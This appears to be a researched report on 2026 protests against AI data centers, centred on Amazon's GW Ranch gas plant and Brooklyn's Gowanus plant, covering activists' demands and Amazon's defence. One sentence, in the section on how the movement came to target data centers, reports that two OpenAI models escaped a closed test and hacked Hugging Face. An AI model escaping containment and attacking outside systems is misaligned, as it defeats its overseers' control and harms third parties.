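Thursday's protest is the best documented of the four. Storlie (2026), in *Gowanus Groups Call on Governor to Reject Expanded Brooklyn Generating Station*, describes demonstrators at the plant's gates at sunset, chanting in Spanish at Governor Kathy Hochul. Participants included Food & Water Watch, the community organizing group New York Communities for Change, and State Assemblymember Marcela Mitaynes. Eric Weltman, a senior organizer for Food & Water Watch, called on Hochul to shut the plant and "keep data centers out of New York." There is no reliable turnout figure, and there seem to be no reports of arrests at any of the Unplug AI protests.

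The Gowanus Generating Station floats on the waterfront near Sunset Park. It is a "peaker" plant, which runs only when the city's demand for electricity is highest. It is due to close in 2029, but its owner, AlphaGen, wants to keep the site open and replace the generators. The company says the new ones would be twice as efficient and would ease the strain on the grid. At twice the efficiency, they would burn half as much gas for the same electricity, so the plant's emissions would rise only if it generated more than twice as much as it does now.

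The protesters believed that the real purpose was to power AI, and their evidence was mainly the plant's ownership. AlphaGen belongs to ArcLight Capital, an energy investment firm. DigitalBridge, which invests in data centers, bought ArcLight for $1.05 billion. Storlie dates that purchase to May, while a later Gothamist article places it in the autumn, perhaps because the deal took months to complete. SoftBank, the Japanese company involved in the planned 9.2 GW gas plant in Ohio, has bought DigitalBridge. When DigitalBridge announced the ArcLight deal, its chief executive said that AI was driving investment in power plants, transmission lines and on-site generation.

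This gives the owners a motive, and Storlie thought the organizers had good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that AlphaGen has a data center in mind for Gowanus. The plant serves a city grid that has been short of generation since the Indian Point nuclear plant closed, so AlphaGen would have a market for its electricity without any new data centers. Misdary also reported before the protest that Hochul had paused permits for large data centers in New York for a year. The link to data centers is much clearer at GW Ranch, because the plant's only customer will be Amazon's data centers.

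### Press coverage

National reporters paid more attention to Amazon's plant than to the people protesting against it. *Amazon defends climate pledge amid massive gas buildout* (Harder, 2026), published by Axios the day after the rally at AWS was due, covered Hurst's appearance at length but didn't mention the rally. The article included criticism of off-grid gas plants from the head of a startup, who wanted data centers to stay connected to the grid and use less power when the grid is under strain.

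Sympathetic outlets paid more attention to activists. Besides the Democracy Now! interview, the left-wing magazine Truthdig published *Making a Mess of Climate Week* (Ketcham, 2026), about artists and parodic protesters who had spread "chaos" through an event the magazine regarded as greenwashing.

The blog Watts Up With That?, which disputes mainstream climate science, published two hostile but quite different accounts of the week. *Is climate activism dead?* (2026), a guest post from September 25, called Climate Week "less a citywide uprising than a climate-industry trade show." Two days later the blog ran *Protesters ERUPT at Climate Week NYC over data centers* (2026), in which Marc Morano, who edits the like-minded site Climate Depot, discussed activists disrupting the week.

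The trade show comparison fits Climate Week as a whole, which included more than 1,000 events. Harder also noted that corporations had become more prominent. Four protests and an interrupted panel were a small part of the week, but without turnout figures, it is unclear whether the protests themselves were small. "Disruptive" is accurate for Climate Defiance, which wanted people to know that it had stopped a panel. The Unplug AI protests were more conventional, with speeches and banners outside buildings.

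### The campaign since September

Stand.earth has continued to press Amazon over GW Ranch through a petition on the website of Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon. The petition is addressed to Jassy and to Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, with a copy to Hurst. Its signatories, writing as Prime members and customers, ask Amazon to stop expanding gas power at GW Ranch and to use no new fossil fuels for any of its data centers.

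The campaign page has no launch date or signature count. Stand.earth appears to have written it after Amazon's role became public in August, because it names Amazon as the company behind the plant. The text probably dates from before Texas's pause on data center permits ended in November, since it refers to the pause as though it were still in force.

On Friday, November 6, activists gathered in the rain across the street from Senator Chuck Schumer's apartment building in Brooklyn. They wanted him to block the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make it easier to build data centers and pipelines (Pak, 2026, *New Yorkers protest data center bill outside of Chuck Schumer's Brooklyn apartment*). They also objected that the bill would weaken environmental and historic preservation laws (The Indypendent, 2026, *New Yorkers Tell Schumer*). Climate Families NYC and Rise and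 Resist, both sponsors of the September week, helped organize the protest, and Liat Olenick of Climate Families NYC spoke. The organizers thought Schumer was at home, but he didn't come out.

Protesters returned to the Gowanus plant on November 12. By then they were also fighting AlphaGen's plans for a second floating peaker nearby, the Narrows Generating Station. Misdary (2026), in *Expansion proposal for Brooklyn plants fuels data center fears*, reports that State Senator Andrew Gounardes told them Sunset Park was "not a dumping ground for dangerous energy projects." AlphaGen's chief executive, Curt Morgan, said in a press release that the company wanted to start a conversation about cleaner technology as "a bridge to a zero-emissions future." The activists rejected any compromise and wanted both plants closed. The Indypendent's *Sunset Park Organizers Demand Hochul block AI-Backed Gas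 Plant Expansion* (2026), which appears to cover the same rally, shows the activists were still directing their demands at the governor.

In early December, climate advocates and elected officials were still asking state leaders to block the redevelopment, according to City Limits' *Plans to Repower Two Brooklyn Gas Plants Spark Debate* (2026), while the owners maintained that the city needed both sites to meet electricity demand.

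## The activists' case for limiting AI data centers

The groups behind the September protests made three demands. Some wanted companies to stop using new fossil fuels to power data centers. Others wanted a moratorium, a temporary official halt to building data centers, regardless of how they are powered. The third demand was for limits on AI itself, such as regulation or a pause on its use in schools. The organizers of *Unplug AI Week of Action* combined all three in one program, but the demands are independent of one another, and the groups that sponsored the week did not necessarily endorse them all.

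### No new fossil fuels

Stand.earth asks for the least. On the Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon website, it makes two requests of the company:

1. Stop the gas expansion at GW Ranch and build no future phase on gas. If a phase can't run on clean energy, don't build it.
2. Commit to using no new fossil fuels for any Amazon data center, and add this to the company's Data Center Commitment, a set of public promises that Stand.earth says contains nothing about gas or limits on emissions.

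Amazon could agree to both requests and still build as many data centers as it could supply with clean power. Stand.earth concentrates on the later phases of GW Ranch because Amazon can still cancel them. Limiting the gas plant to 1 GW of steady output instead of 5 GW would avoid about 17.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year. That reduction would disappear if Amazon then bought the same power from a gas plant elsewhere, which is presumably why Stand.earth makes the second request. The group counts eight gas plants that developers are building to serve Amazon data centers.

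In its 2025 open letter, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice made a stricter demand, that Amazon power all its data centers with "100% additional, local renewable energy, 24/7." "Additional" means that the wind or solar farm would not exist without Amazon's money. "Local" and "24/7" mean that it must supply power in the same area as the data center and at every hour. Taken literally, the demand rules out nuclear power as well as gas. Stand.earth (2025) also called for local, round-the-clock renewable energy after the previous year's Climate Week.

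The Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, also wants to change how data centers get their power. Its principal advisor, Jeremy Fisher, said data centers "can and should be powered with renewable energy" in *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe*, an article for the environmental news site Grist (Yoder, 2026). Project Drawdown, a nonprofit that studies climate solutions, takes a similar position in *Data centers can’t come at the cost of community health*. It wants companies to disclose their energy use, water use and emissions, and it wants regional rules because the effects spread beyond any one city. It singles out privately powered data centers as a threat to the climate and nearby communities.

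### A moratorium on construction

Food & Water Watch leads the national campaign for a moratorium. More than 230 organizations signed its first letter to Congress, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). By June 2026, more than 520 had signed a second letter, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The second letter narrowed the demand from a halt to all new data centers to a halt to new "hyperscale" ones, the very large facilities that companies such as Amazon and Google use.

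Greenpeace USA and Third Act, which both sponsored the September protests, signed the June letter, but the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy did not. Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch suggested to Yoder that some large groups were following Democratic politicians, many of whom have welcomed data centers. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler one for the Sierra Club is that it believes data centers can run on clean power.

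Supporters of a moratorium disagree about what should end it. Third Act wants time "to get it right." GreenLatinos, an environmental group, wants strong federal regulations first, while MediaJustice, which campaigns on technology and race, wants communities to have more power over projects. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, said people should consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly, so the pause she supports might never end. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a time-limited moratorium so that states, local governments and utility regulators can write rules before developers build more.

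### Limits on AI itself

The Unplug AI organizers blamed AI for eliminating jobs and spreading disinformation as well as for using energy. In their invitation to the Google protest, they wrote that society could pause the technology while working out how to use it for good. Their demand for a pause on AI in schools follows from this view, and by itself would barely reduce data centers' electricity use.

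Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have combined this demand with the previous one. According to the AI Now Institute, they announced a bill in March 2026 that would halt data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. This would give AI companies a strong reason to accept regulation, but it would also delay a data center running entirely on solar power until Congress had dealt with issues unrelated to emissions.

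Amazon Employees for Climate Justice also wants limits, but on Amazon rather than on AI as a whole. In its letter, the group demands that non-managers get a real say in how Amazon uses AI, including in any layoffs that result, and that Amazon stop supplying AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

Some protesters do not object to AI. In early September, hundreds of people demonstrated outside a G20 event in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where technology executives were speaking. One demonstrator, a former teacher, said he was not against technology but doubted that the people inside should decide how it develops (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*).

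### The premises behind each demand

The activists' case has five main premises. The table shows which of them each demand needs.

| Premise | No new fossil fuels | Moratorium | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gas plant built now will burn gas for decades | Needed | Needed if the reason is climate | Not needed |
| The world has little room left for emissions | Needed | Needed if the reason is climate | Not needed |
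| Clean power is cheap | Needed, unless companies should build less | Not needed, and weakens the case | Not needed |
| Much AI use does not justify its cost | Needed only where clean power falls short | Needed for a long halt | Needed |
| Communities bear the pollution, water use and bills | Helpful | Needed if the reason is local harm | Not needed |

**Gas plants commonly operate for 30 years or more.** Once a company has paid for its turbines, most of the remaining cost is fuel, so it has good reason to keep running them as long as the electricity is worth more than the gas. At a steady 5 GW, GW Ranch would emit about 660 million metric tons of carbon dioxide over 30 years. By Amazon's 2040 net-zero deadline, the first turbines would be about 13 years old and the last perhaps nine.

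**There is little room left for emissions.** Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and warming depends mostly on the total that people have ever emitted. Any limit on warming therefore also limits how much more people can emit. For 1.5°C, the stricter goal of the Paris climate agreement, the remaining amount equals only a few years of emissions at the current rate. For 2°C, it equals roughly two decades. Amazon's workers wrote in their letter that the world has "just a few years" to stop disastrous warming, which fits the stricter goal better. Even under the 2°C goal, a plant running into the 2050s would use up some of the remaining amount, and others would have to emit less.

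McKibben's argument that solar and wind can replace gas relies on the premise that clean power is cheap. That premise makes Stand.earth's requests look reasonable, because Amazon could meet them without giving up much computing. But it also weakens the climate case for a moratorium on data centers, because the easier it is to run them on clean power, the less reason there is to stop building them.

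Meyer answers that data centers take clean power away from other users. Amazon outbid Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington state, in an auction for an enormous solar farm in Oregon. "You haven't grown the pie," he told Yoder. His argument holds for any solar farm that would have supplied other customers anyway, but not for a new one that exists only because Amazon paid for it, unless Amazon also uses up land, equipment or grid connections that other projects need. The workers are demanding "additional" power to address this problem.

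**Much AI use isn't worth the harm it causes.** This premise has the least evidence. Amazon's workers describe orders to build AI tools for "wasteful use cases," and they object that Amazon Web Services helps oil companies drill for more oil and gas. They have firsthand knowledge, but they don't estimate how much computing goes to such uses. The case for a long moratorium depends heavily on this premise because a moratorium would stop useful computing as well as wasteful computing. The case for a short pause depends only on the weaker claim that waiting for better rules would do less harm than building under the current ones.

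Activists say data centers harm nearby communities by polluting the air, straining water supplies and raising electricity bills. In a live show during a New York Climate Week, the podcast Computer Says Maybe featured KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution, who campaigns against pollution from Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer in historically Black neighborhoods. Food & Water Watch quotes MediaJustice as saying that developers disproportionately choose low-income communities, communities of color and rural areas.

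This premise is stronger in Memphis than in Pecos County. GW Ranch has few neighbors, and it has no grid connection, so it won't add power line costs to other people's bills. Local air pollution and water use are still fair concerns there, but the case against the plant is mostly about the climate.

### How the climate movement came to target data centers

Earlier climate protests in New York had other targets. McKibben helped lead the People's Climate March in September 2014, which he told Democracy Now! that day was the largest American political gathering on any subject in many years. By 2019 he was concentrating on finance. In an article he discussed on Democracy Now! that September, he called money "the oxygen" of global warming and argued for pressuring the banks and investors behind fossil fuels. Stop the Money Pipeline, one of the sponsors of the 2026 protests, takes its name from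 this strategy.

By Climate Week 2025, activists had added data centers to their targets. Stand.earth marched with other opponents of data centers in that year's Make Billionaires Pay March and took a banner to a Microsoft showroom in Manhattan. At its event on AI, speakers accused technology companies of presenting AI as a climate solution to excuse the pollution from their data centers. Older campaigns also continued, with a Stand.earth panel urging the actors' pension plan to sell its fossil fuel investments.

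The movement had meanwhile lost its main national project. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed on December 31, 2025, after Donald Trump's return to the presidency ended its hopes of federal legislation. Yoder reports that its former campaigns director, Saul Levin, turned to opposing data centers, and that a group chat he had started for opponents grew to about 350 members in 40 states. The Sunrise Movement, whose members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in 2018 to demand a Green New Deal, now had local groups fighting data centers in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing, Michigan.

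Those activists joined fights that residents had already started, often with some success. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 facilities, worth nearly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Some of those delays may not last. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board and planning commission rejected a $16 billion data center for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developer sued and the township settled (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Big Tech is desperate'*). Construction then went ahead.

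Opposition to data centers also crosses party lines, as support for the Green New Deal never did. Gallup found that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed having a data center in their area. A right-wing nonprofit, Humans First, called the July 18 national day of protest, according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, predicted a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the early 2010s. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Reuters count of 142 demonstrations in 42 states in July.

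On August 10, students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, DC, after a training session run by the Sunrise Movement, the Young Democratic Socialists of America and QuitGPT, a group that campaigns against OpenAI. Sunrise said police arrested 13 people (Common Dreams, 2026). The students were as concerned about jobs, drinking water and OpenAI's political influence as they were about emissions.

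Four days later, protesters in pink vests danced through the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington, pretending to be rogue AI agents. They were mocking a July incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a closed test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. GeekWire reports that both protests belonged to a campaign called "Dump Big Tech," with events in more than 20 states. Protesters in New York made similar complaints during Climate Week in September.

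Technology companies also made themselves easier to criticize by retreating from climate promises that activists had once welcomed. McKibben points out that Amazon's emissions rose 16% last year and Google's 18%. Google had pledged to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030, but they have risen by more than 80%. Meta left RE100, a group of companies committed to renewable electricity, because its investments in new gas power made it ineligible.

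### Amazon's own workers

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice is older than the campaign against data centers, and at first it asked only for a company climate plan. In 2018, Amazon had no comprehensive climate plan and did not publish its emissions. A group of technology workers who owned company shares filed a shareholder resolution asking for a plan, and more than 8,700 employees signed a letter in support, according to the group's *Who We Are*. The board opposed the resolution, and shareholders voted it down.

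The workers then organized a walkout for September 20, 2019, as part of an international climate strike. More than 1,700 had promised to take part by the day before, when Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, announced the Climate Pledge. Amazon also published its carbon footprint for the first time. The group says it "won" the pledge. Given the timing, the planned walkout very likely influenced at least when Amazon made the announcement, though Amazon might have adopted some climate target without it.

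Speaking out became riskier after that. Fortune (2020) reported that in January 2020, more than 300 employees published statements under their own names, defying a company policy that they said put their jobs at risk.

The group turned its attention to AI in its open letter of November 2025, arguing that Amazon was "casting aside its climate goals" to build AI and that the company's annual emissions had grown by roughly 35% since 2019. Amazon told Fortune (2025) that it had not abandoned its climate commitments and that the claim was "categorically false." Amazon can keep a target for 2040 while its emissions rise in 2025, so the two statements don't quite contradict each other, but every year of growth makes the target harder to reach.

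The letter lists its 1,235 Amazon signatories by job title rather than name. They include principal engineers, members of Amazon's own sustainability staff, warehouse workers and delivery drivers. About seven times as many people signed in 2019. Fear of losing their jobs may have deterred some people this time, since Amazon laid off 30,000 corporate employees between late 2025 and mid-2026. The new letter also asked people to agree with much more, including demands about immigration enforcement and the war in Gaza.

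In June 2026, Amazon engineers testified to Seattle's city council in favor of regulating data centers. The council was considering a one-year moratorium, which it later passed. Patrick Schloesser, who works for Amazon Web Services, contrasted the company's $200 billion of planned capital spending with its layoffs. Amazon replied that it had no plans to build data centers in the city and respected its employees' right to voice their opinions.

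Human resources staff then questioned three of the workers, who filed a complaint accusing Amazon of violating a Seattle ordinance against employment discrimination based on political ideology, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls* (2026). Amazon said it was checking whether the engineers had presented themselves as speaking for the company, which employees may do only with approval. It denied planning to fire them or telling them it might, according to iFeng's *因批评AI数据中心迅速扩张，多名亚马逊工程师遭内部调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. According to the complaint, Amazon explicitly told one of them that dismissal was possible.

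The group now has more than 1,000 members and depends on donations, according to the Arabic-language Financial Times article *موظفو «أمازون» يواجهون سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). It is one of the few formal worker organizations at the big cloud computing companies. Its co-director, Eliza Pan, a former Amazon program manager, wants any new limits on OpenAI and Anthropic to cover Amazon too. Members have recently handed out leaflets in Seattle, where Amazon has about 50,000 office workers. They hope that Democratic gains in the midterm elections will bring tighter oversight of data centers.

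Unlike outside groups, these workers know how Amazon uses AI, and the company has changed course under pressure from them before. But a thousand members is a small share of Amazon's office staff, and the company has far more money at stake now than in 2019. Rosner-Uddin puts its expected capital spending this year at about $220 billion, most of it for data centers.

### Whether the focus on AI is a distraction

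People who share the activists' goals can object that data centers are the wrong priority. Data centers use about 7% of American electricity, and power plants are only one source of emissions. Vehicles, buildings, factories and farms also produce them, and halting every new data center would not change those other sources. Campaigners have limited time and money, and any they spend on fighting data centers can't go toward closing coal plants or replacing gas furnaces.

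New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) makes a related argument from the left. It argues that the mainstream climate strategy of switching a growing economy to renewable energy is failing, whether or not developers build all the proposed data centers and gas plants. If so, activists could win every local fight and still fail to stop climate change, which is a reason to seek further measures alongside a moratorium. Frederick's complaint about the Climate Defiance protest concerned AI's other dangers, not larger sources of emissions.

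The activists' main reply is that data centers matter because they are growing fast. They could account for about a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that Yoder cites. In Washington state, new gas infrastructure for data centers could add 13.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to about 14% of the state's current emissions. Aru Shiney-Ajay, who leads the Sunrise Movement, fears that this growth will "undo a huge amount of the progress" toward clean energy. Stopping a power plant before anyone has paid for it is also usually easier than closing one that is already running.

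A single project can be large enough to justify a campaign. The Financial Times compares the 33 million tons in GW Ranch's permit with the emissions of 7.6 million gasoline cars. A more realistic figure, for a steady 5 GW, is 22 million metric tons, or the emissions of about 5.6 million cars. Few other decisions by a single company would make as much difference as dropping the project, provided that Amazon didn't burn the gas elsewhere.

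Activists also see campaigns against data centers as a good way to recruit people. Nivi Achanta, who runs a Seattle climate group called Soapbox Project, told Yoder that the city's moratorium campaign was "a very good on-ramp" for people who felt powerless about climate change. They could watch the council vote and see a result within weeks. If these people go on to work on other climate issues, the campaign adds to the movement's capacity rather than diverting it. So far the evidence for this is mostly the impressions of organizers, who tend to favor their own campaigns.

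The breadth of the opposition could also cause trouble later. Levin says people join these fights for very different reasons, such as concern about climate change, hatred of AI or a belief that the building will be ugly. They may agree only on blocking the data center. A resident who objects to a large industrial building on nearby farmland may well object to a solar farm there too.

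## Amazon's case for building its own gas power

Amazon argues for GW Ranch on the grounds that customers already want more computing than it can supply and a grid connection in Texas takes years. The company says that if it pays for a new power plant at the site, it can serve those customers without raising anyone else's electricity bill, then move the campus to the grid once a connection is ready. It also says its commitment to reach net-zero emissions by 2040 has not changed.

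Amazon spokesperson Margaret Callahan made most of these points in August. Kara Hurst, the company's chief sustainability officer, first spoke publicly about the plant on September 21 at Axios House, the Climate Week event that Harder covered.

### Demand and the wait for the grid

On July 30, Andy Jassy told investors that AWS was growing at its fastest rate in 18 quarters because of AI. According to Thomas, he also said that customers wanted more computing than AWS could provide and that the shortage would last well into 2027. Amazon wrote in its 2025 sustainability report that it added more data center capacity that year than any other company, including more than 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter.

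This shortage is a better argument for the first phase of GW Ranch than for the later ones. Customers may still be waiting for capacity in 2027, when the plant is due to deliver its first power, but nobody knows whether AWS will still be short of capacity when the plant could reach 5 GW.

Matt Garman of AWS also makes a national argument in *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (Garman, 2026). He compares building data centers to building the interstate highways, except that private companies are paying. He writes that the countries that lead in AI will benefit most from it, and that the more than 100 local moratoriums under consideration could put the United States behind for generations. This argument for building quickly favors gas only if gas is the quickest source of power, which is doubtful for developers who, unlike Pacifico, don't already have turbines.

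Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap* explains that developers can build an off-grid plant without the approval of a utility or grid operator, which avoids one source of delay. The wait to connect to the Texas grid grew longer in August, when Governor Greg Abbott in effect halted data center approvals until regulators could audit the proposed projects, but Amazon had already chosen GW Ranch by then.

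Luke Metzger, who runs the advocacy group Environment Texas, told Webb that off-grid data centers give up "much cleaner electricity" from a grid with growing amounts of wind, solar and batteries. The grid's average mix is cleaner, as he says, but a huge new customer would also make some of the grid's gas plants run more, so the difference in emissions would be smaller than the average suggests.

Amazon partly answers Metzger by promising to move to the grid later, but it has not given a date. The move would also be expensive, because Texas's draft rule would require Amazon to post $250 million in security for a 5 GW connection. But a campus with its own power plant could be an unusually helpful grid customer, because it could switch to its turbines whenever the grid was short of power.

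### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Amazon's cost argument depends on how utilities set their rates. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and other fixed costs and sells 20 TWh of electricity, so it has to collect $50 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. A new data center then buys another 4 TWh.

If serving the data center adds $100 million a year in new lines and equipment, the utility has to recover $1.1 billion from 24 TWh, or about $46 per megawatt-hour, and everyone's bill falls. If it adds $400 million, the charge rises to about $58, and households help pay for equipment built for the data center. The break-even point in this example is $200 million, which is what the data center would pay at the old rate. Regulators can prevent the increase by charging the data center directly for the extra equipment.

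Bills can also rise because electricity itself becomes more expensive. In a wholesale market, the most expensive power plant needed at a given hour usually sets the price for all of them. If a large new customer makes a more expensive plant necessary, every buyer pays more until someone builds new supply. Charging the data center for its own power lines doesn't prevent this increase.

GW Ranch would avoid both effects as long as it stays off the grid. Pacifico would sell the plant's power to Amazon, no utility would have to build anything for the campus, and Amazon would not compete with Texas households for electricity. If demand for AI collapsed, Amazon, Pacifico and their lenders would be left with the unneeded turbines, and utility customers would not have to pay for them. Amazon's argument is sound on the narrow question of grid charges.

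### Costs that would remain

Varun Sivaram, who runs the startup EmeraldAI, raised the main objection at Axios House. He argued that companies building private power plants compete with utilities for turbines and for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. He said this competition raises prices for utilities, which pass the increase on to customers. He also called private power a bad deal for AI companies because it is expensive.

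Off-grid plants make this competition worse because each needs its own spares. Developers have announced about 90 GW of on-site gas projects since the start of 2025, according to Thomas, and buyers already wait years for turbines. Sivaram's point follows from ordinary supply and demand, though he has an interest in the debate. He leads an alliance, backed by Nvidia and Google, that promotes grid-connected data centers able to cut their power use when supplies are tight. Asked about his point, Hurst didn't address the price of turbines, but said that "the grid needs a lot of work" and that Amazon was investing in its reliability.

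Gas could also become more expensive. At a steady 5 GW, GW Ranch would burn roughly 1 billion cubic feet a day, or about 1% of American production. One plant of that size would probably have little effect on national prices, especially in West Texas, which has often had more gas than its pipelines could carry. If developers built all 90 GW with the same share of spare capacity as GW Ranch, the plants would burn around 12 billion cubic feet a day, enough to affect heating and electricity bills across the country. Most of those projects will probably not go ahead. Data centers on the grid would also increase gas demand, but efficient combined-cycle plants would burn less gas for the same electricity.

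Finally, other customers would lose the lower rates that a large buyer can bring. In the example above, they saved about $4 per megawatt-hour when the data center was cheap to serve. An off-grid campus can't lower anyone's rates because it doesn't help pay the grid's fixed costs.

### What has happened to bills

Garman calls it "misleading" to hold data centers responsible for all the increases in electricity bills. Among states with many data centers, he writes, electricity costs rose in some, including Illinois and New York, and fell in others, including Indiana and Mississippi. In Texas they grew more slowly than the national average. He blames rising rates mainly on an old grid, in which about 70% of power lines are more than 25 years old.

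CTV News gives the more common explanation, that bills have spiked as utilities charge consumers for infrastructure that serves the AI boom. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents communities opposing data centers, warns in *What You Need to Know About AI Data Centers* that speculative construction could raise rates further.

Garman's comparison is good evidence that data centers don't always raise bills. But it doesn't show what people would have paid without the data centers, because fuel prices, storm damage and state policy also affect rates. An old grid is only a partial defense, since a large new customer can force a utility to upgrade its lines sooner.

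His Texas example also weakens the argument for GW Ranch. If rates there have grown slowly despite all the data centers on the grid, building off the grid does less to protect Texas families. When Amazon signed a White House pledge about electricity costs, it said it already fully pays the energy costs of its data centers, including new generation and grid upgrades. If that is correct, a grid-connected campus in Pecos County should not have added much to household bills either, and the main advantage of leaving the grid would be speed.

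### The Climate Pledge

"The world looks different now than when we cofounded the climate pledge," Callahan said in the New York Times article that Oman Observer republished, but added that Amazon's commitment had not changed. Hurst said at Axios House that Amazon remained committed to the pledge, would buy clean energy "where and whenever possible," and would continue to grow.

She acknowledged that Amazon doesn't know all the ways it will reach net zero and said it would not be "an easy, linear path." The pandemic nearly doubled the company's business, then supply chains broke down, and now AI is increasing its need for power.

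Net zero allows Amazon to keep producing some emissions. The company plans to cut emissions from its operations and suppliers, then "neutralize" the rest by paying for measures such as forest projects and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It could therefore keep the pledge with GW Ranch still running in 2040. But if the plant were still supplying 5 GW, Amazon would have to neutralize about 22 million metric tons of emissions a year from this site alone. Using the turbines only as backups, or shutting them down, would avoid most of that.

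Amazon also points to 40 carbon-free energy projects in Texas, totaling about 10 GW of capacity. None of them can supply GW Ranch while it is off the grid, and whether they meaningfully cancel its emissions is disputed. Pacifico has said it plans up to 0.75 GW of solar panels and 1.8 GW of batteries at the site. The panels would average perhaps 0.2 GW over a year, about 4% of what a 5 GW campus needs.

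### Amazon's emissions

Amazon emitted 80.85 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, up 16% from 69.55 million in 2024, according to its sustainability report. Emissions were 58% higher than in 2019, the year of the pledge, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025*. That implies a 2019 total of about 51 million tons.

The table breaks down the 2025 total. The amounts are approximate because Amazon gives rounded percentages.

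| Source | Share of total | Million metric tons | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including construction | 76% | 61 | Up 20% |
| Direct operations, mainly deliveries | 19% | 15 | Up 2% |
| Purchased electricity | 5% | 4 | Up 34% |

About 10 million tons of the increase came from the supply chain, which includes the steel and concrete in new buildings, equipment manufacturing, and deliveries by other companies. Amazon attributes its growing footprint to the expansion of its business in online shopping and in AI and cloud services. In McDonnell (2026), *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*, Hurst said more specifically that data center construction was driving the increase and would continue to do so for years.

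Amazon's revenue has grown by 156% since 2019, much faster than its emissions, so its emissions per dollar of revenue have fallen by 38%. Amazon cites this fall as evidence that its strategy is working, and says it expected emissions to rise at first. But climate change depends on total emissions, and even emissions per dollar rose by 3% in 2025, the first increase since Amazon began tracking them.

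Running Amazon's data centers has so far contributed little to its reported emissions, partly because the company counts its renewable energy purchases against the electricity it uses. But the first gigawatt from GW Ranch would add about 4.4 million metric tons a year, more than Amazon reported for all its purchased electricity in 2025. To bring its 2025 total down to zero by 2040 in equal steps, the company would have to cut about 5.4 million tons every year. The annual emissions of a plant supplying 5 GW would cancel out four years of those cuts.

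Amazon's report lists no target for total emissions before 2040. On November 17, the company added a 2030 target, but it covers emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity Amazon uses. In *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*, Hurst (2026) promises to cut this rate by 65% from its 2019 level. She says this will show whether Amazon is cleaning up its electricity supply, regardless of how much the company grows.

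Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses corporate climate plans, objected that the goal doesn't require lower total emissions. Amazon could triple its electricity use between 2019 and 2030, meet the goal, and still emit 5% more from electricity than in 2019. Clancy (2026) also notes in *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* that Amazon has not disclosed its 2019 baseline, so outsiders can't tell how close it already is to the goal. The goal is relevant to GW Ranch because it covers the electricity all of Amazon's operations use.

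### The Data Center Commitment

During Climate Week, Hurst said Amazon would try to be more open about the environmental effects of its data centers (Angelo, 2026, *‘Hold us accountable’ on data centers, Amazon sustainability chief says*). On October 2, Garman announced the Data Center Commitment. Inside the Suits' *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026) lists its main promises and ways outsiders could check them.

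| Promise | How and when to check it |
|---|---|
| No nondisclosure agreements with government agencies about its projects | Public records for each new site from October 2, 2026 |
| Prices that cover the energy and grid upgrades its data centers need | Utilities' filings in each state |
| Annual figures for energy use, water use and the share of carbon-free power | First figures due by October 2027 |
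| Backup generators at new sites that meet the EPA's Tier 4 standard | Each new air permit |
| More than $1 billion over five years for communities with data centers | October 2031 |

The money will pay for free community college, training in trades, and home energy upgrades, among other things, according to Capelouto (2026), in *Amazon launches new data center commitments*. McKibben correctly predicted that Amazon would offer towns more money. ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026) presents the program as a reaction to growing opposition. Spending on the program averages $200 million a year, about 0.1% of Amazon's expected capital spending in 2026.

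Ending nondisclosure agreements could help residents considerably, because they often can't find out who is behind a data center until late in the approval process. Publishing energy figures would also help, although a single company-wide total would not show how much gas GW Ranch burns. Much of the rest describes what Amazon says it already does.

As Stand.earth complained, none of the promises in the table addresses gas or limits emissions. The closest is the promise to apply Tier 4, a strict standard for engine pollutants such as soot and nitrogen oxides, but it covers only backup generators. It would not limit carbon dioxide from the turbines that supply GW Ranch around the clock.

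### Federal and state support

President Trump has backed gas plants for data centers as part of a policy he calls "energy dominance," which favors oil, gas and coal over wind and solar. He issued an executive order in 2025 to make data centers easier to build and operate, and federal agencies have since introduced policies to speed up construction. Earthjustice says his administration is also using AI as an excuse to approve gas plants faster and weaken health and environmental laws.

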